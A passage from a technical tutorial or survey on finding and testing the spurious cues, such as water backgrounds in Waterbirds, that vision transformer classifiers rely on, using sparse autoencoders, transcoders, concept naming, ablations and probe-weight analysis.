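The kinds of concepts that can be found depend on the layer examined. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) draws on 6,600 hand-named features from every layer of a supervised ViT, CLIP and DINOv2. Early features mostly respond to colours and lines, and late ones to objects and their parts. For example, one feature in the first layer responds to an L-shaped corner only if the corner fits the patch grid, while one at layer 5 responds to the foreheads of many kinds of animal.

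An ocean background could show up as a texture of ripples in an early layer and as "ocean" in a late one. The last layer is a sensible place to start an audit because it is closest to the decision. An audit of backgrounds should also cover at least one earlier layer, because Joseph and colleagues suspect that diffuse cues such as backgrounds are easier to isolate there, before they mix with other features.

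An SAE can be trained on the class token or on patch tokens. The classifier uses only the final class token, which is a reason to train the SAE on it, but this gives one code per image and no location. Patch tokens show where in the image a feature responds, which is why Lim, Choi and colleagues (2025) built a patch-level SAE for CLIP in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*.

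Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) leave auditors with a great deal to read. Joseph and colleagues found that each patch token in a CLIP ViT-B/32 activates 300 to 700 features, with the highest counts near the centre of the image. With 49 patches per image, one photograph produces roughly 15,000 to 34,000 feature activations in a single layer. Tokens in GPT-2, a language model, average only 20 to 50 features each. The CLIP figures come from SAEs with an L1 penalty, and a stronger penalty would lower them. The class token activates few features in the early layers and many more from about layer 6 or 7.

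Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, trained on both kinds of token and settled on much smaller numbers. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that covers all layers at once, and varied its size and sparsity on ImageNet. More active features and a larger dictionary both improved the reconstruction but made single features respond to a wider mix of images. As a compromise, they chose 35 active features and a dictionary of 6,144, eight times the length of the activation vector. A transcoder reconstructs something different from an SAE, so the 35 doesn't contradict the 300 to 700, but the difference shows how much the length of the concept list depends on the tool.

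A large dictionary can include features for rare cues, such as a watermark on one image in a thousand. Joseph and colleagues used 49,152 features, which takes about 75 million weights per layer, nearly as many as all of ViT-Base. Most of those features had little visible effect. The researchers tested this by fixing one feature at a very high value in every patch and measuring how CLIP's relative scores for 5,000 words changed. They call a feature steerable if the effect is strong and concentrated. They found 1,322 steerable features in a sample of 12,000 from layer 11, and the usual share in the deeper layers was 10 to 15%.

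Single entries of the activation vector were steerable about as often as SAE features. In a sample of a quarter of each, steering the entries reached about 50 of the words, and steering the features reached about 550. The dictionary has 64 times as many features as the vector has entries but reached only about 11 times as many words, which suggests that many features duplicate one another or do something these words can't describe. The test also sets features to values they may never reach on an ordinary photograph, so the model may not rely on a feature even if it is steerable.

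An SAE can learn a feature only for something that varies in its training images. Joseph and colleagues trained general SAEs on ImageNet and others on task images, including rotated, cropped and flipped copies of Waterbirds. Task images are safer for unusual cues, such as coloured patches beside skin lesions, because ImageNet is unlikely to contain many examples of them.

However, task images contain the spurious correlation. Klotz and colleagues list "feature composition" among the known failures of SAEs, in which concepts that often occur together merge into one feature. In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water, so a single "waterbird on water" feature would encode both efficiently. Switching that feature off would remove the bird along with the background. Adding images in which the two occur apart favors a separate feature for each.

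The activations should come from the finished classifier, because full fine-tuning changes them. Settings from a paper may not carry over to a different ViT. In *ViSAEBench*, Gohil, Sheng and Feng trained 60 SAEs on ImageNet-1k activations from five ViT-B models, and most of the variation in SAE quality came from which ViT was used. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* accepts an SAE only if it leaves less than 15% of the variance in the activations unexplained, which is a practical minimum standard.

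### Other ways to find concepts

If the auditor already suspects a cue, a concept activation vector is simpler than an SAE. The auditor can train a linear classifier to separate images with and without the cue, then use its weights $v$ as the vector. Pahde and colleagues fitted this kind of direction for timestamps.

Labels help a good deal when they exist. Klotz and colleagues trained linear probes to recognise attributes of birds from CLIP's image embeddings, and none of the SAEs they tested recovered the attributes nearly as well. But a direction $v$ learned from labelled examples can also pick up other features that correlate with the concept in those examples. If the pictures with water also contain more ducks, $v$ will point partly towards "duck".

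Non-negative matrix factorisation suits a quick look at one class and needs no labelled concepts. Take 100 photographs of waterbirds with 576 patches each, and stack the patch activations into a matrix $A$ with 57,600 rows. The method looks for two smaller matrices without negative entries such that

$$A \approx UV$$

Each row of $V$ is a concept direction, and each row of $U$ gives the amount of each concept in one patch. If $V$ has ten rows, the auditor gets ten heatmaps for every photograph, one per concept. Because the method can only add concepts, not subtract them, it tends to find parts of the image, such as plumage, reeds and open water.

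Non-negative matrix factorization also requires non-negative activations, but the residual stream has many negative values. An auditor can use the hidden units of an MLP block and set their small negative values to zero, or choose a variant that allows negative entries in $V$. A rare cue is unlikely to get one of only ten rows in $V$, so an SAE is better for a search across all classes.

For CLIP there is a method that delivers the names along with the concepts. SpLiCE (sparse linear concept embeddings) describes an image embedding $y$ as a sum of word embeddings:

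$$\min_{w \ge 0}\; \lVert Cw - y \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$$

Each column of $C$ is the CLIP embedding of a vocabulary word, and $w$ contains the words' weights. The loss has the same form as an SAE's, but the dictionary is fixed in advance. The decomposition of the mallard photograph might be mostly "duck", with some "pond" and a little "reeds".

SpLiCE needs no training run and no naming step, so it is a good first check on a zero-shot classifier or a linear probe on CLIP. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* that it can't discover concepts outside its vocabulary. It also works only on the final representation, which Chen and colleagues say limits how much it can change the model.

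A concept bottleneck model builds the concepts into the classifier instead of extracting them from a trained one. One layer predicts a fixed list of concepts, such as "webbed feet" and "hooked bill", and the final prediction uses only that layer. This makes sense for a developer who can still choose the model and knows which concepts should matter. It can't explain an existing classifier, because it replaces that classifier with a new one.

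Kulkarni and colleagues combine sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with concept bottlenecks. They delete the SAE features that score worst on tests of naming and steering, then train a small bottleneck for the concepts a user requests. The method raised interpretability scores by 32.1% and steerability scores by 14.5%, averaged over several larger systems that use the image encoder.

Cross-layer transcoders are the tool for asking how concepts in one layer produce concepts in another. An SAE reconstructs the activation it receives. A transcoder takes the input $x^l$ of the MLP block in layer $l$ and predicts the block's output $y^l$, with help from the codes of all earlier layers:

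$$z^l = \phi(W^l_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x^l), \qquad \hat{y}^l = \sum_{l'=1}^{l} W^{l' \to l}_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z^{l'}$$

The transcoder's learned weights connect features across layers directly, which circuit tracing can use. A 12-layer model needs 78 decoder matrices. With 6,144 features per layer, a transcoder for ViT-Base would have about 425 million weights, five times as many as ViT-Base itself. Chen and colleagues note that transcoders mainly capture the MLP blocks and reflect attention only indirectly. This matters for a spurious background, such as a pond, because attention carries information from the background patches to the class token.

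SAEs remain a reasonable default for a general search. *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces* (2025) found that SAEs gave the best trade-off between staying faithful to the original embeddings and using few concepts.

### Giving a feature a name

A newly trained SAE has thousands of numbered but unnamed features. The simplest way to name one is to look at the images that activate it most. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports that naming is much easier if the display also shows the most active patch and the class with the strongest response.

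Top images can mislead an auditor when the collection contains a spurious correlation. Suppose a feature responds to the bodies of waterbirds and ignores the background. If its ten top images come from the Waterbirds training set, each has a 95% chance of showing water, and the chance that all ten do is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. An auditor could easily name the feature "water". In a set with balanced backgrounds, all ten would show water only about once in a thousand times.

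Checking where in the image a feature is active helps to settle such cases. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) points out that a label for the whole image can't show whether a feature responds to an object or to its surroundings, and uses datasets with a label for every pixel instead. An auditor can do something similar with Waterbirds, because every bird comes with an outline. If a feature named "water" is active only inside the outline, the name is wrong.

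The images that activate a feature most strongly aren't always the best ones for interpreting it. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, describe a feature for weakly stained tissue that may respond most strongly to empty microscope slides. They had GPT-4.1, a multimodal language model, name features from example images, then tested whether each name predicted which held-out images would activate the feature. Chance accuracy on this test is 50%.

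For satellite images, names based on the most extreme examples scored 65.0%, compared with 71.2% for names based on examples from the upper half of the activations. For tissue, the most extreme examples scored 63.6%, compared with 69.9% for the best range. Using the most extreme examples did not lower the score for synthetic faces, which contain few outliers. Using more examples raised scores on every dataset. For the faces, the score rose from 48.2% with 1 image to 60.9% with 24.

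A model that can interpret images can name features at a scale no person could. *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models* (2025) gives such a model the images that activate a feature most strongly, along with the regions responsible, and asks what they have in common. If every example contains both a duck and a pond, the model may name the wrong one, as a person might.

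The other approach is to match each feature against a fixed vocabulary. ViSAE, the toolbox presented in *Inside the Visual Mind*, trains an SAE on a purpose-built set of probing images, matches every feature to the closest concept in CLIP's shared space of images and text, and stores the matches as a dictionary. An auditor can then interpret a new photograph by looking up the features it activates.

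The vocabulary has four levels, modelled on stages of human vision: primitives such as "red" and "edges", textures and shapes such as "striped", objects and their parts, and scene-level concepts such as "jumping" and "above". Named features include "dotted fur" in the patch tokens of layer 6 and "cat" in the class token of layer 11.

The probing set has 64,000 images and 16,000 concepts. According to *Inside the Visual Mind*, it covers concepts 20 times as efficiently as ImageNet and improves the accuracy of the names by 28.7% over existing concept sets. ImageNet-1k has about 20 times as many images, so the first figure may mean only that the probing set covers about as many concepts. That would still save most of the computation. The gain in accuracy suggests that the choice of vocabulary matters a good deal, but an auditor can't determine from a relative improvement how many of the names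 are right.

The strongest concepts in ViSAE's output aren't necessarily the ones that drove the prediction. In one of its examples, the model labelled a photograph of a waterbird "landbird" with 54% confidence. The four strongest concepts were "bird" (7.09), "water" (3.90), "tree" (2.53) and "rock" (2.46), so "water" was stronger than either land concept.

### Testing whether the names are right

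One way to test a feature's name is to check it against human annotations. The bird photographs used to build Waterbirds are labeled for 312 attributes, such as belly pattern. Klotz and colleagues count a feature as active on an image if its value is above zero, then compare the active images with those that have the attribute. They measure the overlap with the F1 score, which combines the share of active images that have the attribute with the share of images with the attribute on which the feature is active.

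Often no single feature matches a concept, because the concept is split across several. Suppose 100 images show water, and one feature responds to the 60 ponds while another responds to the 40 seas. The pond feature has an F1 score of 0.75 and the sea feature 0.57, but together they score 1. Klotz and colleagues therefore add features one at a time, choosing each to cover what the earlier ones missed, and stop when the score no longer improves. Groups of up to three features consistently matched the attributes better than single features did. An auditor who tests only the best-matching "water" feature may leave much of the concept untested.

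A feature can match an attribute but respond to something that appears alongside it. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image-editing model to make pairs of photographs that differ in one attribute, for example by changing a plain breast to a spotted one. If the names are right, the features for "spotted" should switch on and those for "plain" should switch off.

With Top-K SAEs on bird images, the match with the annotations kept improving up to a dictionary of 2,048 features, while the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. Larger dictionaries apparently contain more features that fit an attribute by coincidence. The researchers recommend moderate sizes, and for the bird images two of the four SAE types matched the annotations best with 512 features or fewer. Those SAEs work on one embedding per image, so an SAE for patch tokens may well need a larger dictionary.

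Scores that are easier to compute are poor substitutes. In the same study, a widely used score for whether a feature responds to similar images hardly changed when the researchers replaced trained SAEs with untrained ones. Chen and colleagues used a monosemanticity score as one of their two criteria for choosing 35 and 6,144, so those settings are only a starting point for an auditor.

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different method. One model captions each cell of a four-by-four grid over the image. A language model guesses the concept from the captions and activations of five images, then uses its guess to predict the activations on ten others. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. It was near zero when the researchers shuffled the captions, as it should be.

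All 27 combinations of SAE, image model and dataset reconstructed the activations well, explaining at least 89% of the variance, but their average naming scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. None of the standard measures of SAE quality correlated strongly with the naming score.

Sixteen people took the same test for two features, "branches" and "water". Their results correlated with the language model's at 0.62 over 14 images, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. This weakly supports the automatic score. A low score is also hard to interpret, because either a vague caption or a meaningless feature can cause it.

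To test a feature's name, Kulkarni and colleagues feed a blank white image to LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, set that feature of its CLIP encoder to a fixed value, and ask for a single word. LLaVA answered "dishwasher" for a feature named "dishwasher", but "shadow" for one named "rubble". Of 65,536 features, 18.8% scored above average both on this test and on how well the name fitted the images. If the two scores were unrelated, the share would be 17.0%, so how well a name fits the images is a very weak guide to whether the feature will pass the test.

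Meissen and colleagues applied their test of names to directions fitted to known facial attributes. The true names scored 88.2% and automatic ones 85.2%. For SAE features, the best average scores on their three datasets were between 67% and 71%. Automatic naming works well when a direction matches a single attribute, and the lower SAE scores probably reflect features that don't correspond to any one thing.

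### When no word fits

Some features have a clear pattern but no obvious name. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, both the researchers and 16 outside participants found SAE features easier to interpret than neurons at every layer. The middle layers were the hardest to interpret, with features that responded to things like the narrow space between two objects or a vanishing point. Other cues, such as the traces of JPEG compression that Stojnić and colleagues studied, leave nothing to describe.

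Matching a feature against a vocabulary always yields a closest word, which hides cases where no word fits. An auditor should set a minimum match quality and leave features below it unnamed. A larger vocabulary helps only up to a point. Kulkarni and colleagues measured the share of words in three lists that became the name of at least one feature. It was 96.3% for 1,197 visual concepts, 55.3% for 7,827 concepts related to ImageNet, and 28.0% for 20,000 common English words. They conclude that SAEs often miss concepts a user wants. Part of the shortfall may come from near-synonyms, since a feature named "pond" leaves "pool" unused.

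If the vocabulary has no word for a cue the auditor cares about, a concept activation vector can supply a direction for it in the model's activation space. To name a feature that no single word describes, a phrase usually works better than a label that doesn't fit. For example, Xiang and colleagues' model produced "orange circular marker" for skin images, a phrase that would be in few vocabularies.

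An unnamed feature may still influence the prediction. Joseph and colleagues found features that hardly changed CLIP's preferences among 5,000 words, even at full strength. One of their explanations is that the list lacked the right word. The auditor should therefore identify these features by number, record their top images and most active patches, and test them alongside the named ones.

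## Testing which concepts drive the predictions

An auditor who extracts a ViT's concepts may find "forest" listed for nearly every photograph of a landbird. This shows that the network represents forests, as almost any ViT trained on a large image collection will, but the forest may not affect the prediction.

### Present but not used

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, demonstrated the difference between representing a concept and using it to make predictions. They added a microscope lens to a share of the melanoma images in a skin-lesion dataset, varying the share from 0% to 90% in steps of 10%, and trained one convolutional network on each version. They then compared two of the networks on the same audit images, in which 10% of melanomas had the lens. The 0% network was trained without the lens, but its early layers still represented it because early layers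 encode much of what is in an image. This network began to filter the lens out four layers before the output. In the network trained at 40%, the lens kept a large share of the representation all the way to the class scores.

Linear probes, a common way to look for a concept, gave false alarms when Rane and colleagues kept the clean network fixed and changed only the audit images. As the correlation between lens and melanoma in those images rose from 0.30 to 0.94, the importance a probe assigned to the lens also rose, reaching as much as 12% of the total for all the concepts tested. A probe may use any information in the activations, so if nearly every melanoma in the audit images has a lens, it can find the lens by finding the melanoma. A probe for "water" fitted to the Waterbirds training images has the same weakness, so auditors should fit such probes to images in which the background and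 the bird vary independently.

Rane and colleagues' own method models the variance of each layer using all the concepts and the label together, and assigns any shared variance to the strongest contributor. It assigned the lens less than 1% in the clean network's last two layers on all nine sets of audit images. Across the ten networks, the lens's share of the class scores rose from about 0% to 43% as the training rate increased. But in simulations with known answers, the method credited about 22% of the importance to the wrong concepts in the layer before the scores, compared with 39% for the best alternative. They tested it on convolutional networks, not ViTs. A concept can also explain variance in an inner layer without affecting the prediction.

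A score for how much a classifier relies on a concept should at least change when that reliance changes. *Hide and Seek* (2026) tests this for its own method by planting a shortcut at eleven rates from 0% to 100%. As the classifier relied more on the shortcut, the method's scores for the real concepts fell. Their correlation with the resulting gap in accuracy was 0.85 on CelebA and 0.82 on a set of everyday scenes.

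*Representation Is Not Reliance* (2026) compares models trained with and without a shortcut. It extracts candidate shortcut concepts from the model trained with the shortcut and uses example images to find the same concepts in the other model. That model still separates the concepts clearly, and they correlate with the label again when the shortcut does in the images. A concept can therefore predict the label because of the images in the audit set, even if the model was never trained on the shortcut. Auditors need evidence from interventions such as weakening the concepts, which did change what the models relied on.

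### Switching a concept off

In the final layer, an auditor can calculate a concept's direct effect without running the model again. Suppose an SAE has rewritten the final vector $y$ as a sum of concept directions $d_k$ with activations $z_k$. Setting concept $k$ to zero lowers the waterbird's lead over the landbird by

$$z_k\,(w_{\text{waterbird}} - w_{\text{landbird}}) \cdot d_k$$

If "bird" has an activation of 7 and its direction has a dot product of 0.05 with the weight difference, it contributes 0.35. "Water" has a weaker activation of 3 but affects the decision more, because its dot product of 0.4 gives it a contribution of 1.2.

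*Inside the Visual Mind* applies such a test to a Waterbirds photograph that the model called a landbird with 54% confidence. When Li and colleagues set the activations of "tree" and "rock" to zero, the prediction became "waterbird" with 89% confidence. When they raised both to 5.00, about twice their original values, it became "landbird" with 94% confidence. Both edits changed the log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities) by about half a unit per unit of activation. The prediction relied on those two concepts. The example leaves "water" unchanged, so its effect is unknown.

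Earlier layers affect the prediction only through later ones. ViSAE, the toolbox presented in the same work, follows these effects from layer to layer:

1. Encode the representation at layer $L$ into concepts.
2. Set one concept to zero and decode the result back into a representation.
3. Run the next transformer block on it.
4. Encode the output with the next layer's SAE and record how far each concept there has fallen.

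The influence of concept $i$ on concept $j$ is the amount $z_j$ drops when $i$ is switched off, $z_j - z_j^{(i=0)}$. Suppose that switching off "ripples" in the mallard photograph lowers "lake" from 3.0 to 1.2 and "duck" from 4.0 to 3.9. The influences are 1.8 and 0.1, so "ripples" matters mainly through "lake". Repeating this for every concept and layer gives a graph that Li and colleagues call a concept circuit. In their school bus example, colours such as "yellow" appear in the early layers, "vehicle" and "lights" further on, and "bus" and "stop sign" near the end.

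An SAE never reconstructs an activation perfectly, so replacing the activation with its reconstruction changes the later layers even when no concept is removed. To keep this error from distorting the result, an ablation should be compared with the reconstruction that keeps every concept. Alternatively, one can subtract only concept $i$'s contribution, $z_i d_i$, from the original activation and leave the rest unchanged.

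The replacement value matters too. Zero is a natural choice for a concept that is usually off. If a concept is active in almost every image, setting it to zero gives the later layers an input unlike any they normally receive, so the mean is safer. But replacing a concept with its mean shows nothing about images where the concept is already close to its mean.

Switching off one concept at a time can also miss a cue that has substitutes, such as the eight planted cues in Alavi's cat-and-dog network. If an SAE has split water into "pond" and "sea", the auditor should switch off both together. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen active concepts is a useful control.

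Misclassified images can suggest which concepts to test first. Li and colleagues compared the concepts in correctly and incorrectly classified images across 38 classes and sorted the failures into seven kinds, including background shortcuts and colour bias. For canoes that the model called "paddle", the concepts that differed included "holding", "people" and "water". These are differences in what the images contain, so each concept still needs an ablation to test whether it drives the prediction.

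### The layer at which a test still works

An ablation of a background can fail because the information has already moved elsewhere in the network. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measure this with pairs of images, one with a cue and one with the cue removed. After each layer, they replace the tokens at the cue's location with the tokens from the image without the cue, and run the remaining layers. For the originally predicted class, let $s$ be its score on the original image, $s_{\text{without}}$ its score on the image without the cue, and $s_l$ its score after a replacement at layer $l$. They define

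$$W_l = \frac{s - s_l}{s - s_{\text{without}}}$$

A value of 1 means the replacement has the same effect as removing the cue from the image, and 0 means it has no effect. Suppose a forest raises the landbird score from 1.0 to 3.0. If replacing the forest tokens after layer 3 gives 1.2, then $W_3$ is 0.9. If replacing them after layer 10 gives 2.8, then $W_{10}$ is 0.1. The model relies on the forest equally in both tests, but by layer 10 most of the effect no longer depends on the forest tokens.

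Waterbirds is one of Wang and Lu's two main benchmarks. Across datasets and architectures, they found that traces of the cue spread beyond its original location before replacement stopped working in later layers.

In a ViT that classifies from the class token, this loss is partly due to the architecture. The replacement leaves the class token unchanged, and after the last layer the classifier uses only that token, so $W_l$ must be zero there even if the model depends entirely on the background. If switching off "forest" in the patch tokens of a late layer has no effect, an auditor cannot conclude that the model ignores forests. The test has to include the class token or start in an earlier layer.

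### Ranking concepts by learned weights

Testing thousands of concepts on thousands of images requires a great many ablations. Chen and colleagues reduce the work in two ways, both based on a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the SAE but predicts the outputs of the MLP blocks.

For a single image, they estimate the effect of a source concept $s$ on a target concept $t$ from a gradient:

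$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_s}$$

Here $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the two activations. If the effect were linear, $A_{s \to t}$ would equal the drop in $a_t$ when $a_s$ goes to zero. One backward pass gives the estimate for many source concepts at once.

To check a whole set of concepts found this way, Chen and colleagues fix everything outside the set at its mean and measure how much of the class score remains. If the full model scores 10, the model with every concept at its mean scores 2, and the chosen set alone scores 8, the set's faithfulness is (8 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 75%. They also remove the set and keep the rest, where a high score would mean the set left out important concepts. On CLIP, the transcoder's concepts did better than an SAE's on both tests, by 24.4% and 22.1% on average.

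For the model in general, Chen and colleagues use the transcoder's weights, which are the same for every image:

$$w_{s \to t} = \Big\langle \sum_{l \in L_{st}} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{s,l},\; W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{t} \Big\rangle$$

The sum runs over the layers between the two concepts and adds up what $s$ writes into the residual stream there. The dot product with the encoder direction of $t$ gives the strength of the connection. Two concepts can have a large weight by accident, because their directions overlap, even if they rarely occur together. Chen and colleagues therefore multiply the weight by the share of cases in which both are active:

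$$\hat{w}_{s \to t} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}(a_s > 0)\,\mathbb{1}(a_t > 0)\big]\; w_{s \to t}$$

A weight of 8 between concepts that are active together 1% of the time becomes 0.08, while a weight of 1 between concepts active together 40% of the time becomes 0.4.

To test whether these weights identify concepts that matter, the researchers chose 50 ImageNet classes at random, set ten concepts per class to their means, and measured accuracy:

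| Concepts set to their means | CLIP | DINO | Supervised ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Ten at random | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Ten with the highest $w$ | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Ten most often active together with the target | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Ten with the highest $\hat{w}$ | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

The combined weight $\hat{w}$ identified the most important concepts in all three models, and ablating them reduced CLIP's accuracy from 0.60 to 0.22. The evidence is weaker for DINO, whose accuracy fell by 14 points, while random ablation changed accuracy by 3 to 6 points across the models.

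A concept that influences a prediction can still be a good reason for it. To find the spurious ones, Chen and colleagues pick the concept that most influences a class's score. They then collect images of the class from three datasets and count how often each other concept is active alongside that one. A concept is suspect if its global weight is high but its co-activation with the class is low. In a supervised ViT-B/16, this rule flagged "graffiti" for freight cars and "bird feeder" for hummingbirds, both of which match cues found in earlier work. Most freight cars have no graffiti, so a strong connection between the two is suspicious.

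The rule would probably fail to flag water as a spurious cue in Waterbirds. Chen and colleagues classify a concept as "causal" if its weight and co-activation are both high, and 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appear with water. The rule can catch such a cue only on images where the cue is much rarer than in training, which is one reason to combine several datasets.

A high weight with a low co-activation is also, according to Chen and colleagues, a sign of accidental overlap between directions. The validation does not rule this out, because it ablated the concepts with the highest $\hat{w}$, and multiplying by co-activation ranks rare companions such as graffiti lower. An auditor should treat a suspect concept as a hypothesis and test it directly, for example by showing the model graffiti on a wall and recording the score for "freight car".

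### Using the model's mistakes

In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) rank concepts by how much changing each one would have corrected the model's errors. Their method needs class labels for the audit set but no cue labels. For the class "waterbird", a false negative is a waterbird that the model calls a landbird, and a false positive is a landbird that it calls a waterbird. If the model relies on the sea, many of the false negatives will lack sea and many of the false positives will contain it.

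The method first extracts concepts for each class by non-negative matrix factorisation. For every misclassified image, it then takes the activation $a$ and moves it a step of size $d$ in the direction that reduces the loss $\mathcal{L}$ for the correct label:

$$a' = a - d\,\nabla_a \mathcal{L}$$

The model's weights stay as they are. The method breaks both $a$ and $a'$ down into concepts and notes which ones have switched on or off. For each concept, $E_{\mathrm{FN}}$ is the share of false negatives in which the step adds it, minus the share in which the step removes it. $E_{\mathrm{FP}}$ is the share of false positives in which the step removes it, minus the share in which it is added. The score is their mean:

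$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(E_{\mathrm{FN}} + E_{\mathrm{FP}})$$

Suppose an audit set has 40 false negatives and 30 false positives for "waterbird". The step adds "sea" in 26 of the false negatives and removes it in 18 of the false positives, with no changes in the opposite direction. Then

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{26}{40} + \tfrac{18}{30}\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.65 + 0.60) = 0.625$$

The score is above the 0.55 threshold that Vitry and colleagues use, but only by slightly more than one standard error, which is about 0.06 because the model made so few mistakes. A very accurate model may make too few mistakes for the method to work, in which case the researchers suggest targeted stress tests.

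The calculation is simpler than it looks if only a linear layer follows the activations. With two classes, the step for a misclassified waterbird is

$$a' = a + d\,p_{\text{landbird}}\,(w_{\text{waterbird}} - w_{\text{landbird}})$$

where $p_{\text{landbird}}$ is the probability the model gave to the wrong class. Every false negative therefore moves in the same direction, and only the distance differs. A concept scores highly if the classifier's weights favour it and it was missing from the images that the model got wrong. That can also happen to a core feature. If many misclassified ducks have their bills tucked under a wing, "bill" will score highly, although a bill is a legitimate reason to predict "waterbird".

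On Waterbirds, the method flagged 4.3 concepts per run on average. Their activations correlated with the background at 0.39, compared with 0.15 for the other concepts. An automatic labeller described typical flagged concepts as "bamboo" for landbirds and "wave" or "sea" for waterbirds. The results were less clear on CelebA, where the correlations with gender were 0.16 for flagged concepts and 0.12 for the others. The flagged concepts there showed hair, lips and eye make-up, which only partly indicate gender.

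The method also raised some false alarms on models without a bias. Vitry and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits whose colour carried no information about the label. On average, the method still flagged between one and two of about 80 concepts, and these were almost uncorrelated with colour. No concept in these networks scored above 0.7, so a higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but the method would then miss more real cues, including the "sea" in the example.

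Vitry and colleagues tested the method on two ResNets and a small network for the digits, not on ViTs. The method also requires non-negative activations, and a ViT's final vector contains negative values. An SAE's codes are non-negative, so an auditor could instead count the codes that switch on and off, but this adaptation is untested.

### Reading the weights of a linear probe

A search based on errors finds nothing if the held-out images contain no counterexamples. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2026) introduces BEE, a method that looks for cues in the classifier's weights instead. It trains a linear probe on image embeddings from CLIP or a similar model, starting each class's weight vector as the embedding of the class name. If most of the training waterbirds are on lakes, training moves the "waterbird" weights towards "lake", even if no image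 shows that this is a mistake.

To get candidate concepts, the researchers caption the training images automatically and extract keywords. A language model and a dictionary of word relations then remove the keywords that name a class or an example of one. Each remaining concept $c$ gets a score for class $k$:

$$s_{k}(c) = w_k^{\top} M(c) - \min_{k'} w_{k'}^{\top} M(c)$$

Here $M(c)$ is the text embedding of the concept and $w_k$ is the trained weight vector. BEE sorts the scores, smooths them, and draws a straight line from the highest to the lowest. It cuts the list where the curve falls furthest below the line. For ImageNet, the initial processing took 12 hours, and training a probe then took about two minutes.

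With two classes, the score for the favoured class is the difference between the two dot products. With a thousand classes, subtracting the minimum allows a high score when only one other class is far from the concept, so a concept close to hundreds of classes could score highly for all of them. A summary on the researchers' website, bit-ml, describes a stricter version that subtracts the highest score among the other classes.

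BEE is based on the idea that weights drift during training, but its score uses only the final weights. In Waterbirds, the word "waterbird" is probably close to "water" in CLIP's space before any training, so an auditor should compute the score with both the initial and the trained weights. If "water" scores 0.12 with the initial weights and 0.40 with the trained ones, training on the biased images added 0.28 and the other 0.12 came from the class name.

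On Waterbirds, BEE listed "forest", "bamboo" and "grass" among the cues for landbirds, and "water", "lake" and "boat" among those for waterbirds. It found less expected cues on ImageNet, such as "firemen" for the class "fire truck" in a CLIP ViT-L/14 adapted to that dataset. The researchers used an image generator to make 1,000 pictures of a peafowl and 1,000 of a peafowl with firemen, and checked them by hand. The classifier recognised the peafowl in 100% of the pictures without firemen and 5.3% of those with firemen. It labelled 93.4% of the pictures with firemen "fire truck", although none contained a truck.

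Nearly all the errors were "fire truck". An added object could lower accuracy just by distracting from the bird, but that would not explain why the errors were concentrated in one class. Another test gave a less specific result. Adding shrimp and pasta to pictures of a Bernese mountain dog lowered accuracy from 99.8% to 10.6%, but the model classified only 37.2% of the pictures as "American lobster", the class BEE had predicted, and more than half as other wrong classes.

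The firemen also misled models that the researchers had not used to find the cue. On the peafowl pictures, the accuracy of a ViT-L/16 trained on ImageNet fell from 100% to 55.9%, and that of a Swin-B fell to 81.5%. The association therefore seems to come at least partly from ImageNet. Because the drop varies so much between models, a cue found with a probe has to be tested again on the model being released, especially if the developer fine-tuned the whole network.

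BEE can find only cues that appear in the captions. A caption may well include "lake", but it is unlikely to include "JPEG compression" or "slight blue tint".

### When reliance on context is a fault

All these methods can show that a model relies on water, but they can't show that it is wrong to do so. Water is evidence for a duck, and a birdwatcher would reasonably use it to identify a distant shape on a lake. How much weight the model should give it depends on where the model will be deployed.

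Suppose that 60% of waterbirds and 10% of landbirds at a particular lake appear against water. If background and appearance are independent within each type of bird, moving a bird from a land background to water should multiply the odds of "waterbird" by

$$\frac{0.60 \times 0.90}{0.40 \times 0.10} = 13.5$$

In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds appear on water, so the odds that a bird is a waterbird are 361 times higher on a water background than on a land background. In the balanced test set, this factor is 1. An auditor can measure the model's own factor by pasting the same birds onto both backgrounds and comparing the predicted odds. For this lake, a factor of 300 would mean the model relies on water far too much, while a factor near 13.5 would be about what the evidence justifies. A test on balanced images would count both as faults.

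Even the right amount of reliance on the background shifts errors onto birds in unusual places. This may be acceptable when counting ducks, but it is much harder to defend in a skin-cancer classifier, where a coloured patch would make the model more likely to miss a patient's melanoma. The audit therefore has to consider who the errors affect as well as how often the cue is right.

In practice, people often make this judgement quickly and from very little information. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, asked six computer science graduate students to flag spurious concepts in two kinds of classifier. One used image patches as concepts, and the students saw the ten patches that activated each concept most. They were to flag any concept that did not focus on the correct object. The other used words, and they were to flag those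 that seemed irrelevant or non-causal. Two students reviewed each trained model, and their average agreement was:

| Task | Image patches | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.9% | 51.4% |
| Cats and dogs | 82.4% | 44.8% |

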